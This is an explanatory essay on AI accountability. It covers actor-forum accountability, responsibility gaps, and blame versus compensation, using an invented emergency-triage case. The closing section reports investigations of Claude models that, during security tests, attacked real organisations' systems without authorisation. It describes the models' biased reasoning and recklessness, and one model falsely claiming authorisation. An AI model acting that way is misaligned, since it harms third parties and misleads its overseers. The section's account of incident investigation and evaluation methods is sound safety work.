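# Who needs to understand an AI system for accountability to be real

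## What accountability is and what there is to understand about an AI system

AI accountability is the set of arrangements through which people and organisations answer for what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do. Hospitals use these systems to rank patients by urgency, lenders use them to estimate whether a borrower will default, and judges in some countries consult them when deciding whether to grant bail. Most recent systems rely on machine learning, in which a training procedure extracts patterns from many examples and no programmer writes the rules. The developers of such a system may be unable to tell why it produced a particular output. Its users usually know less, and the people it affects may know nothing.

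In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computerisation was eroding accountability and named four barriers to it. So many people contribute to a system that nobody can pick out the one at fault, which is the problem of "many hands". Developers pass errors off as inevitable bugs. People blame the computer. Software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that machine learning has strengthened all four barriers.

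### Actor and forum

Much of the literature on AI takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal, a superior or a journalist. A single hospital may have to answer to several of them at once, each with its own standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

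The definition is deliberately narrow. A company that publishes facts about its product is being transparent, but it has not yet accounted to anyone if no specific forum is scrutinising it. Consulting the public before a launch also falls outside the definition, because accountability concerns past conduct. The definition requires only that consequences be possible. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish but still secure redress.

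Understanding matters for both the actor and the forum. An actor that does not know what its system did has little to report. If the forum cannot follow the report, it cannot ask useful questions about it and has to rely on trust in the actor it is supposed to judge.

Some writers treat the AI system itself as the actor. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, complains that people too often cannot question today's AI, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. Cooper and colleagues reject the phrase "accountable algorithms" because algorithms have no moral agency, and they cite Nissenbaum's comparison of blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. A chatbot can now answer questions about its own output, but it has no money or licence to lose. It makes more sense to treat people and organisations as the actors, and the system's behaviour as part of what they have to explain.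 *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), likewise starts from Bovens and ties accountability to identifiable actors.

### Explanation, blame and compensation

Suppose an emergency department uses a triage tool, a program that rates how urgent a patient's case is from their symptoms and vital signs. A 58-year-old woman arrives with nausea and an aching jaw. The tool rates her case as low urgency, the nurse accepts the rating, and she waits three hours with a heart attack that nobody has recognised. She survives with permanent damage to her heart.

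The case is invented, but this type of error, which clinicians call under-triage, is common. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from 2026, gives rates from 2% to 17.2% across studies, though their definitions varied. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to the AI. Departments without AI also make mistakes. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a study protocol, cites mis-triage rates between 14.5% and 33% under established triage systems. AI may well improve on that record. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 18,000 adults among three triage systems. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI-supported system than with the widely used Manchester system. But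 a tool that saves lives overall can still under-triage individual patients, including the woman in this case.

She, or a forum acting for her, may want an explanation of what happened and why. She may want a finding that some party was to blame, which depends on what that party knew or should have known. Or she may want compensation for her loss, which the law can require with or without blame.

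One of these can easily occur without the others. If the tool erred within a published error rate that the hospital had good reason to accept, and the nurse saw nothing to contradict the rating, an inquiry might explain the event fully and blame nobody. If the supplier had warned against using the tool for patients without chest pain and a manager switched it on for everyone, the inquiry could fault the manager even if no expert could work out why the tool rated this patient as it did. Under strict liability, which requires people to pay for harm they caused even without proof of fault, the patient could receive money although nobody had been careless, provided the tool's rating caused the harm.

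Writers often conflate these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility is frequently confused with liability. Cooper and colleagues distinguish them, calling blameworthy parties who step forward to answer "accountable" and those who step forward to compensate victims "liable". Their use of "accountable" is narrower than Bovens's, which allows an actor to give an account and be cleared. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, add punishment, public reassurance and better incentives to the list of aims, and argue that the aim should determine what information the actor must provide. A hospital that wants to prevent a repetition needs to know much more about the tool than an insurer that only has to decide whether to pay.

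### Five kinds of understanding

To ask whether somebody "understands" the triage tool is too loose a question, because there are several different things to understand about it.

| Kind of understanding | What it would mean for the triage tool |
|---|---|
| The record of human decisions behind the system | Who chose the training data, who set the cut-off for "urgent", who approved the tool for this department, and on what evidence |
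| Its purpose and limits | That the tool ranks adults who can describe their symptoms, and that nobody has tested it on children |
| Its measured behaviour | How often it rates seriously ill patients too low, overall and among women or the elderly |
| The reason for a particular output | What in this woman's data produced the low rating, and what difference would have raised it |
| Its inner workings | How the model's internal computations turn symptoms into a rating |

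The list runs from what people decided to what the machine computes. This order is convenient but is not an established taxonomy, and other writers divide the subject differently. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) separates "global" explanations of a whole system from "local" explanations of one decision. British guidance that Williams and colleagues discuss lists six types of explanation: the rationale of a decision, the people responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. It has no separate type for a system's inner workings, which is reasonable for guidance about explaining decisions to the people they affect.

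A party can understand an AI system in one way but not in others. Cooper and colleagues imagine a cancer detector that is 94% accurate, both in testing and in use. When it misses a tumour, its engineers can reply that the system is performing exactly as expected. They are right about the measured behaviour, but the accuracy figure does not show why the system missed this patient's tumour. The figure also does not automatically excuse anyone, since people chose to release a system with that margin of error.

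Knowing the reason for an output does not reveal the human decisions behind it either. Explanation methods can show which input features weighed most in a prediction. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out that this describes the model without justifying it. A feature carries weight because it helped the model produce accurate results during training, and people chose the training data and decided what result was acceptable. If the woman learns that the absence of chest pain lowered her rating, she can still ask who thought it acceptable to release a tool that relied so heavily on chest pain.

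*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law paper, argues that documentation makes experts accountable for what they say they did, and that sophisticated actors learn to write documents that survive review regardless of their actual reasoning. The paper suggests that AI may have an advantage here, since researchers can inspect a model's mechanism in ways they cannot inspect a human brain. This advantage depends on how far interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, can get.

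Nobody needs all five kinds of understanding in full. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) says that what counts as adequate understanding depends on who needs it, what it concerns and what it is for. It says that accountability requires understanding suited to each party's responsibility, and that an organisation that was obliged to find something out may still be responsible even if it did not know.

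### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is the difficulty of knowing how or why a system produces its outputs. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes three sources of opacity from earlier work and adds a fourth that had received less attention.

One source of opacity is secrecy, as companies conceal data, models and procedures to protect commercial interests. In an Australian case that Cobbe and colleagues cite, an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies because it was a third party's protected intellectual property. A second source is lack of technical skill. The hospital's managers might have every file and be unable to read them. A third is the model itself, because its mathematics does not correspond to the steps of human reasoning, and so even specialists struggle to understand it. Cobbe and colleagues add a fourth,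 which they call unwitting opacity. The people who design, buy and run a system do not think to record what they did, perhaps because they do not see that anyone will need the record.

Each source calls for a different remedy. A court may be able to order a company to hand over a secret, a hospital can hire an expert, and research may make models easier to read. But if the hospital kept no record of which version of the tool was running that night, or of what the nurse saw on the screen, it has none to disclose, and the investigation may have nothing to work on. The difficulty is worse for models that change in use. An investigator may want to rerun the case with altered inputs, and *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) notes that this requires the system to respond as it would have at the time.

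Research has concentrated on making models intelligible. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that this emphasis contributes to unwitting opacity by drawing attention away from purchasing, testing and staffing decisions, where problems often begin. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) gives a compatible example, in which a personnel officer relies on software to rank job applicants. Because she was poorly trained, she doesn't know that the software is unsuitable for the post, and her managers press her to use it anyway. She cannot give a satisfactory account of her ranking, and even a perfectly intelligible model would not fix that by itself. More disclosure does not always solve the problem either, since a company can bury the relevant page among thousands of others, deliberately or through carelessness.

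### Who needs to understand

The people around an AI system are usually classified by role, and Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six. Creators build or own the system, which in the hospital is the software company. Operators, such as the nurse, give it inputs and receive its outputs. Executors make decisions informed by those outputs, and here that could be the nurse or a doctor. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, in this case the woman. Data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into the training, here earlier patients. Examiners, such as whoever runs the inquiry, audit or investigate. In a military operation, analysts would operate the system, the mission commander would be the executor, and a tribunal might examine the order afterwards.

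Their aims differ and sometimes conflict. Creators want to improve performance, executors want to decide well, and decision-subjects may want to challenge the result. A loan applicant who understands the scoring model can try to change the score, which the lender may regard as gaming the system. McDermid and colleagues add accident investigators, courts and insurers to these groups.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, found such categories too coarse. Doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model in one scheme, and both also fit the label "executor" because they make decisions informed by the model. Yet they need different explanations because their medical knowledge differs. A person's needs also change with experience while the role stays the same. Suresh and colleagues instead describe what people know separately from what they want.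 Knowledge may be formal (theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and it may concern machine learning, the field in which the model is used, or the wider social setting. What people want is divided into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. Under this scheme, a triage nurse with twenty years' experience and a new recruit are different audiences. A patient's knowledge of how her own pain feels also counts as relevant, though a scale from novice to expert would leave it out.

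The criticism is sound as a guide to designing explanations, but accountability is hard to establish without roles, because duties attach to them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) makes developers answerable for design flaws, deployers for inappropriate applications and users for operating mistakes. Here, a developer is the organisation that builds or trains the model, a deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, and an operator is the person who works with its outputs or supervises it. Tomsett's scheme would split this last role between operator and executor. The same party can be an actor in one relationship and a forum in another, as when a hospital answers to its patient and demands answers from its supplier.

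In the case of the woman's heart attack, all three could have failed: the training data may have been thin, the rollout careless and the nurse hurried. They would then share the blame, however hard it was to divide. A responsibility gap, by contrast, is a harm for which nobody seems to deserve blame, because nobody could foresee or control what the system did. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist.

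## Whether blame depends on understanding the system

The argument that responsibility gaps exist goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias thought that learning machines would cause harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone, because blame requires knowledge and control, and nobody has enough knowledge of a learning machine or enough control over it. If he was right, much of the blame that people now assign for AI failures is undeserved.

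### The argument for a gap

Matthias starts with ordinary devices, whose operating manuals pass control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the devices will do in normal use. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, responsibility returns to the manufacturer, because nobody expects a candle to explode in normal use.

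For a learning machine, nobody can write the manual. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, he misses a meeting, and the delay costs a lot of money. The manufacturer replies that the lift had changed its own parameters since it left the factory. Separated into steps, the argument runs:

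1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so its maker cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its operator cannot predict this either, and often cannot supervise the machine, because it works too fast or has better information than she does.
4. So neither of them is responsible for what the machine does, and there is no better candidate.
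5. People will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, and so such cases will multiply.

The second step rests on a history of programmers losing control. In an old rule-based system, a programmer could read and correct every stored rule. A neural network stores its knowledge in a large matrix of numbers, so she can only infer what it has learned by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a system improves through trial and error, so she has to let it make mistakes.

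Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a related argument that it would be unethical to use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asks whom a court should try for the war crime. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but if they had warned that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deployed it. If the aircraft learns from experience, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commander who sent it is also unfair, because the commander did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their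 commanders' control but too immature to answer for what they do.

Matthias's responsibility gap depends on ignorance, while Sparrow's would remain even if people knew more about how the weapon works. Sparrow allows that a merely unpredictable weapon would resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the firing accepts that shells may land off target and remains responsible when they do. His gap opens only when the machine really chooses its own targets, in a sense of choosing that he admits is somewhat mysterious. The emergency department's triage tool rates patients and has no goals of its own, so for tools like it, Matthias's argument is the one to answer.

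Even that version does not fit every system. If the triage tool's parameters do not change after release, the developer can test exactly what hospitals will use. The second step then rests only on the fact that testing never covers every patient.

### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps, and that systems that do not learn can cause them too. Matthias described a culpability gap, in which people do wrong or cause harm but each has a legitimate excuse.

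A gap in moral accountability opens when people can no longer explain their actions to one another. A doctor who takes a diagnosis from a deep learning system, for example, may be unable to tell her patient what it is based on. Public accountability requires officials to explain their decisions to citizens and public bodies. The gap here is partly organisational, because much of the discretion case officers once had over welfare benefits has moved to software specialists and data analysts, often at private contractors whose work the public rarely sees. The remaining gap is in what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. Their example is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that protecting people's privacy is somebody else's job.

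A better understanding of the model would help the doctor a great deal, but it would not help the manager at all, because she does not think the harm is her concern.

### Culpable ignorance and earlier decisions

Matthias's first step needs a qualification, because ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who had a duty to find out. A surgeon who did not know about a patient's allergy because she never opened the notes is to blame for the reaction. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. Suppose the hospital never checked how the triage tool rated patients without chest pain, and a few hundred old records would have revealed the problem. Its managers should have known that the tool was dangerous for these patients.

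This reply works only if checking would have revealed the danger. If the low rating came from a rare combination of age, temperature and heart rate that no reasonable test would have included, the managers' ignorance excuses them. It may also be unclear how much checking the duty requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that lawyers now dispute this. Standards of care for AI are still unsettled, unlike those for building bridges, on which people broadly agree.

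Another reply is that someone who wrongly decided to take the risk can be blamed even if nobody foresaw the particular error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians, and a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads although she knows that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. In both cases, knowing that the system was unpredictable was reason enough not to deploy it.

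They argue that explainability is therefore not necessary for blame. It is not sufficient either, because experts might work out what a system did after months of study, even though nobody who built or ran it could have known in time. They are more hesitant about tracing blame to technology developers, who have less power over managerial decisions.

Matthias partly anticipated this reply. In a note to the lift example, he concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it may well be the main point for an inquiry. He also dismisses statistical knowledge, saying that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors and therefore does not help to settle who is responsible.

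This is the weakest part of his argument, because people can deserve blame for imposing a risk even if they cannot predict who will suffer from it. The artillery officer cannot say where a given shell will land, but he knows roughly how widely shells scatter, and it would be reckless to ignore this when firing near a village. Likewise, a developer who knew that a tool missed one heart attack in fifty would know something important for deciding whether to release it, even if she could not say which patients it would miss.

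But tracing blame back doesn't always lead to someone who did wrong. If the hospital tested the tool, trained its staff, watched the results and had good evidence that the tool did better than nurses alone, then the decision to deploy it was reasonable, and nobody deserves blame for it. Knowing that some errors were inevitable isn't enough to make the hospital blameworthy, because every hospital knows this about every procedure, and blame on that basis would raise the same injustice that worried Matthias. Whether the decision was wrong depends on how large the risk was, what the alternatives were and what the hospital did to limit the harm. To judge this, an inquiry needs to know the tool's measured behaviour and known limits, but usually not its inner workings.

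Organisations can also prepare for blame before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing the whole arrangement of people and machines so that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person understands its abilities and limits well enough and recognises that she may have to answer for it. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance, as a condition of holding office. This eases Sparrow's worry about treating commanders unfairly, since the officer has volunteered, and it gives the forum somebody to question and perhaps to punish. But agreeing to take the blame does not mean the officer has done anything wrong, and an officer who knows nothing about the weapon will have little to tell the forum.

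### Accidents without anyone to blame

Some philosophers think there is no gap worth worrying about. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and they argue that it can accept the same from AI, provided that the technology reduces risk overall and for each person affected, and that the tolerated failure rate is as low as technologically feasible.

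Matthias accepts that blameless accidents happen. He describes a technician remotely steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller leave it to engineers to say what is feasible. Engineers may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect of them, and the public may reasonably disagree. Courts have faced this problem in medicine, where judges have become less willing to let professional opinion alone decide what counts as negligence. This is a good objection about who should set the standard, but it does not show that somebody must be to blame whenever a system that meets a fair standard harms a patient.

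Others argue that the people involved remain responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by spreading responsibility along the military chain of command. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) makes the broader claim that human intention shapes every layer of a machine learning system. This usefully corrects talk of machines acting on their own, but people can intend to build a system without intending, or being able to foresee, a given output.

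Nearly twenty years after his paper, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the way to close the gap is to take on the big technology companies and rich people who can afford to break the rules. He was complaining about people who escape responsibility, which is a different problem from the one in his paper, where no one was responsible.

### Many hands

Nissenbaum's problem of many hands would remain even if every model were fully understandable. Cooper and colleagues explain the problem using the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, under which a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it by acting faultily. When many people are involved, it is hard to trace who caused the harm.

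Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a partly automated car. One company makes the car, another supplies its digital systems, and a third may supply the machine learning, which draws on data from other people's driving. Public agencies set the technical standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver. When the car crashes, each can blame the others. Bureaucracies and corporations produced this problem long before AI did. An engineer who understood the car's model perfectly might discover that it had mistaken a pedestrian for a shadow, but she would not learn from the model who should have caught the fault before the car went on sale.

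Suppose the supplier trained the hospital's triage tool on too few women, a product manager set the cut-off for "urgent" too high, the hospital's buyer accepted the supplier's figures without checking them, and a ward manager cut the training session to twenty minutes. If an inquiry cannot find out who did these things, better records would solve the problem. But records would not help if the inquiry found out everything and concluded that each person was slightly careless and that nobody was careless enough to deserve serious blame for a damaged heart. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci compare this situation to pollution, where it makes little sense to hold individuals legally liable for their tiny shares, although others can still criticise them and governments can still discourage the behaviour.

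One option is to blame the organisation, which could have seen how the small failures added up even if no employee could. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the debate about AI has focused on who did something and is liable for it, and has neglected the duty of care that comes with a task. If the hospital had given one person the task of checking that the tool suited the department, blame would be easier to assign afterwards.

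People who build AI do not always distinguish the problem of many hands from opacity. In *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, an AI engineer says it is difficult to blame anyone because the systems are probabilistic. This is evidence of what engineers believe, and they have some interest in believing it, but a system's randomness does not hide who approved it. The paper also describes companies that deflect blame through disclaimers, terms of service and design choices, which no advance in explaining models would stop. Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, also objects that the focus on opacity reflects too narrow an idea of accountability. She regards accountability as a social practice with actors, forums and shared norms.

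### Different information for blame and compensation

Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. He concludes that a maker who cannot predict a machine's behavior can be neither morally responsible nor liable for it. The claim about liability does not follow, because the law can make people pay for harms that were not their fault.

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), builds on this distinction and separates the question of who is to blame for a harm from the question of who has to compensate the victim. It argues that the two questions require different information and that neither answer entails the other. Whether opacity undermines accountability therefore has to be asked separately for blame and for compensation.

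In the triage case, blaming the hospital would require knowing much more than holding it strictly liable would. To blame the hospital, an inquiry would have to find out what its managers knew about the tool, what they should have checked and what else they could have done. Under strict liability, a court could make the hospital pay without knowing any of this. It would need to know that the hospital used the tool, that the low rating caused the three-hour wait and that the wait damaged the woman's heart. The department's records might show that the rating caused the wait, and a cardiologist could testify about the damage. Neither inquiry would necessarily have to find out why the tool produced the rating. A public compensation fund could require even less proof, and Matthias mentions taxation and insurance as ways of sharing the cost of blameless accidents.

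An AI system's opacity can still make compensation harder to get where the law requires proof that a product was defective or that somebody was careless. This difficulty results from the legal rule, which legislators can change.

Blame is still necessary even when victims are paid. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that a company that can easily afford the damages has little reason to behave better, and that risky conduct escapes liability if it hurts nobody. The ICML paper also asks how people should rethink efforts to make models more understandable. If blame depends mostly on what people knew about error rates and limits, a hospital that wants to be accountable may get more from testing and record-keeping than from software that explains each rating.

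### Whether reliability is enough

A person can therefore deserve blame for using a system that nobody can explain. Whether using one is wrong in itself is a separate question. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, presents the case that it is not wrong, then argues against it. The bioethicist Alex John London wrote in 2019 that doctors have often used treatments that worked without knowing why they did. He argues that where medicine lacks causal knowledge, insisting on an explainable system over a more accurate one harms patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests.

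Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend a theory they call computational reliabilism. It holds that researchers are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them is reliable, meaning it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Reliability depends not only on test scores but also on how people specified and maintained the system and on what experts know about the subject. A program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces might score well on a test but would still fail their standard, because expert knowledge doesn't support the idea that faces reveal criminality.

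On this view, a hospital that relied on a well-validated triage tool acted properly, and the woman's injury was a misfortune. That seems right as a judgement about the hospital's general policy. It is less helpful to the nurse, because she can't tell from a 95% accuracy rate whether the tool is wrong about this patient. The choice London describes between accuracy and explanation may also arise less often than he supposes. Buijsman cites several studies that looked for a clear trade-off between the two and did not find one.

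### Justification in place of explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree that people can trust what they do not understand. People trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and regulators, even though researchers still do not fully know how it relieves pain. Understanding does not guarantee trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent algorithm that ranks patients for donor kidneys. Its criteria are sensible, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car, so anyone who learned how it worked would trust it less.

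They think reliability needs a moral justification alongside it, and they rely on a distinction between two sorts of reason. A motivating reason moves someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act. Suppose a man gives blood because he fears he has an infection and knows the blood service will test for it. His motive explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test and put nobody at risk.

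Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations, which a second method produces after the decision, seem to offer motivating reasons but do not. Suppose a model refuses a loan to an applicant called Steve. A popular method called LIME constructs a simple linear model that would also have refused him, and Steve learns which factors weighed most in that simple model. But the simple model closely approximates the original only for cases similar to Steve's. Another applicant would get a different simple model, and neither would show how the original works. Babic and Cohen (2023) had earlier called this kind of explanation "fool's gold".

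The paper argues that people instead deserve an acceptable ethical defence of how the use of the system distributes benefits and harms. In its example, 100 kidney patients are in a queue. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the rest go to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, a Black patient, is number 57. Those who run the queue would have to defend his place by pointing to factors such as need, the likely success of a transplant and the years of life it would add, which looks very hard to do here. According to the paper, the people responsible for an unjustified decision are blameworthy.

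This accounts well for complaints about policy. Tom objects mainly to the queue, and a list of the features that lowered his score would not answer that objection. Muralidharan and Savulescu also prefer justifiability to transparency, but their standard is more demanding. They think the algorithm itself should help people understand why its decision is correct.

The argument is less convincing about individual decisions. Babic and colleagues compare the person reviewing an algorithm to an appeal judge, who assesses the reasons in the trial judge's opinion, not her actual motives. But the trial judge wrote those reasons to support her own decision. If a model gives no reasons, the hospital has to write them, and a resourceful hospital can find a respectable reason for almost any ranking. Babic and colleagues admit that an appeal judge would care about evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.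 Finding such evidence requires looking into how the decision was made, which an opaque model prevents. Similarly, the red sports car rule affected so few patients that it might never show up in the overall distribution of kidneys, and people in the example know about it only because the algorithm is transparent. A sound defence of the queue also wouldn't reveal that a clerk had mistyped Tom's age.

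An unjustified decision also does not necessarily make the people responsible for it blameworthy. The people who ran the queue may have checked everything they had a duty to check and still missed the fault, in which case they would have an excuse even though their decision was wrong.

### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

Buijsman first argues that accuracy is not enough even if, as his opponents assume, only outcomes matter. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and experiments have found people ignoring good advice from AI or following bad advice. An organisation also has to correct the system's mistakes over time. Some are easy to diagnose without examining the model's inner workings. For example, when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the moon's shape and colour explained the error. Subtler errors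 are harder to trace, and developers who do not know why a system fails may struggle to fix it.

He concedes that the explanation methods researchers have tested mostly fail to improve people's decisions, and that hoping for targeted repairs may be wishful thinking, since developers can do little beyond retraining a model. He also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. So his objection corrects reliabilism more than it refutes it. The relevant measure is how well people and the system perform together. Boğa's trial of AI-supported triage, which counted deaths in the department, provides this kind of evidence, and a hospital could legitimately cite it in its defence.

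Buijsman's second reason for wanting explanations does not depend on outcomes. People should be able to steer their own lives and challenge particular decisions about them, and facts about a system's general performance are of limited use for that. He thinks hospitals need to be able to explain the final decision, but with the right division of labour they can do this while the model remains opaque, so they need not wait for explainable models.

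In one of his examples, an AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would narrow them down. The doctor then explains her diagnosis by citing the test results, without mentioning the AI. In another, a health insurer automatically pays claims that an AI system scores highly enough. The rest go to an employee who judges them without AI, so that a human can give reasons for every refusal. He advises against systems whose output has nearly the same content as the decision, because then the person can only agree or disagree with the output.

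The triage tool is a system of that kind. A tool built on his advice would give the nurse no rating, but it might prompt her to ask about jaw pain or order a heart tracing. She could then defend her decision with what she found.

This would make the nurse's own conduct much easier to judge, but the opaque model would still have some influence. The sepsis system affects which tests a doctor runs, and she can explain her diagnosis from the results she has without knowing that a test the system failed to suggest would have changed it. The nurse would be in the same position if the tool did not prompt her to ask about the woman's jaw. To judge whether anyone was at fault for that omission, an inquiry would have to examine what the people who built and tested the tool could have known about the cases it misses.

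## What developers can find out about their own models

A developer has better access to its AI system than anyone else. The developer has the training data, parameters and logs, and can rerun the model as often as it can afford to. If the supplier of the triage tool can't find out why the tool missed a heart attack, the hospital and the patient probably can't either.

The supplier ought to foresee the harm its tool may do, take reasonable steps to prevent it, and explain any harm that still occurs. To foresee harm, the supplier mainly needs to know the tool's measured behaviour. It can prevent some harm without knowing the cause, for example by telling hospitals to ignore a low rating whenever a patient has jaw pain. Removing the fault is harder, because the supplier must either know what causes it or retrain the tool without being sure that will work. To explain one patient's case, the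 supplier needs to know why the tool gave a particular output and have a record of what people decided.

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, had to explain several of its own failures. It published a long account of what it could and could not find out.

### Four intrusions during security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident and examined why the models acted as they did.

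In all four incidents, the model attacked a real target during an exercise in which it was supposed to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions, in exercises built by an outside partner, said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours and, as is standard in such tests, without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public products.

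A developer that keeps good records can still take months to notice an incident in them. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, but the search missed some runs. Staff discovered the fourth incident, which dated from January, only in August, when they were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found no other case as serious.

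The investigators started with the reasoning that the models write between actions. They also cut transcripts off at chosen points and questioned the model as if a person had interrupted it. In other tests they edited the transcript, perhaps by adding a sign that a system was real, and ran the model from that point many times to see whether its actions changed. They also used interpretability tools to compare the model's internal activity with what it wrote.

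In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September, it had decided that this assessment relied too much on the models' own statements, and it attributed the intrusions to two faults it had seen before in milder forms. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm.

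### Why the models acted as they did

The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. To check whether the evidence had supported its talk of a simulation, investigators showed each result it had received to fresh copies of the model, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in its reasoning at only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

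Recognising the evidence that the system was real might not have helped much. The investigators returned to the point just before the model committed to its harmful plan and added stronger signs of this. The share of runs in which the model reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before. Telling the model unambiguously, in a single line, that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out. A reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next move, and 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

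Claude Opus 4.7 did similar harm for a different reason. It had found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. When the investigators asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, and in 75% of its answers it also claimed to have authorisation. When they asked who had granted this, it admitted every time that nobody had authorised it to attack a real company's system. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of runs in which it accessed the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was read-only. An explicit instruction from the operator stopped the access entirely. Training models to recognise the real internet would have done little to prevent this intrusion, because Opus 4.7 had already done so.

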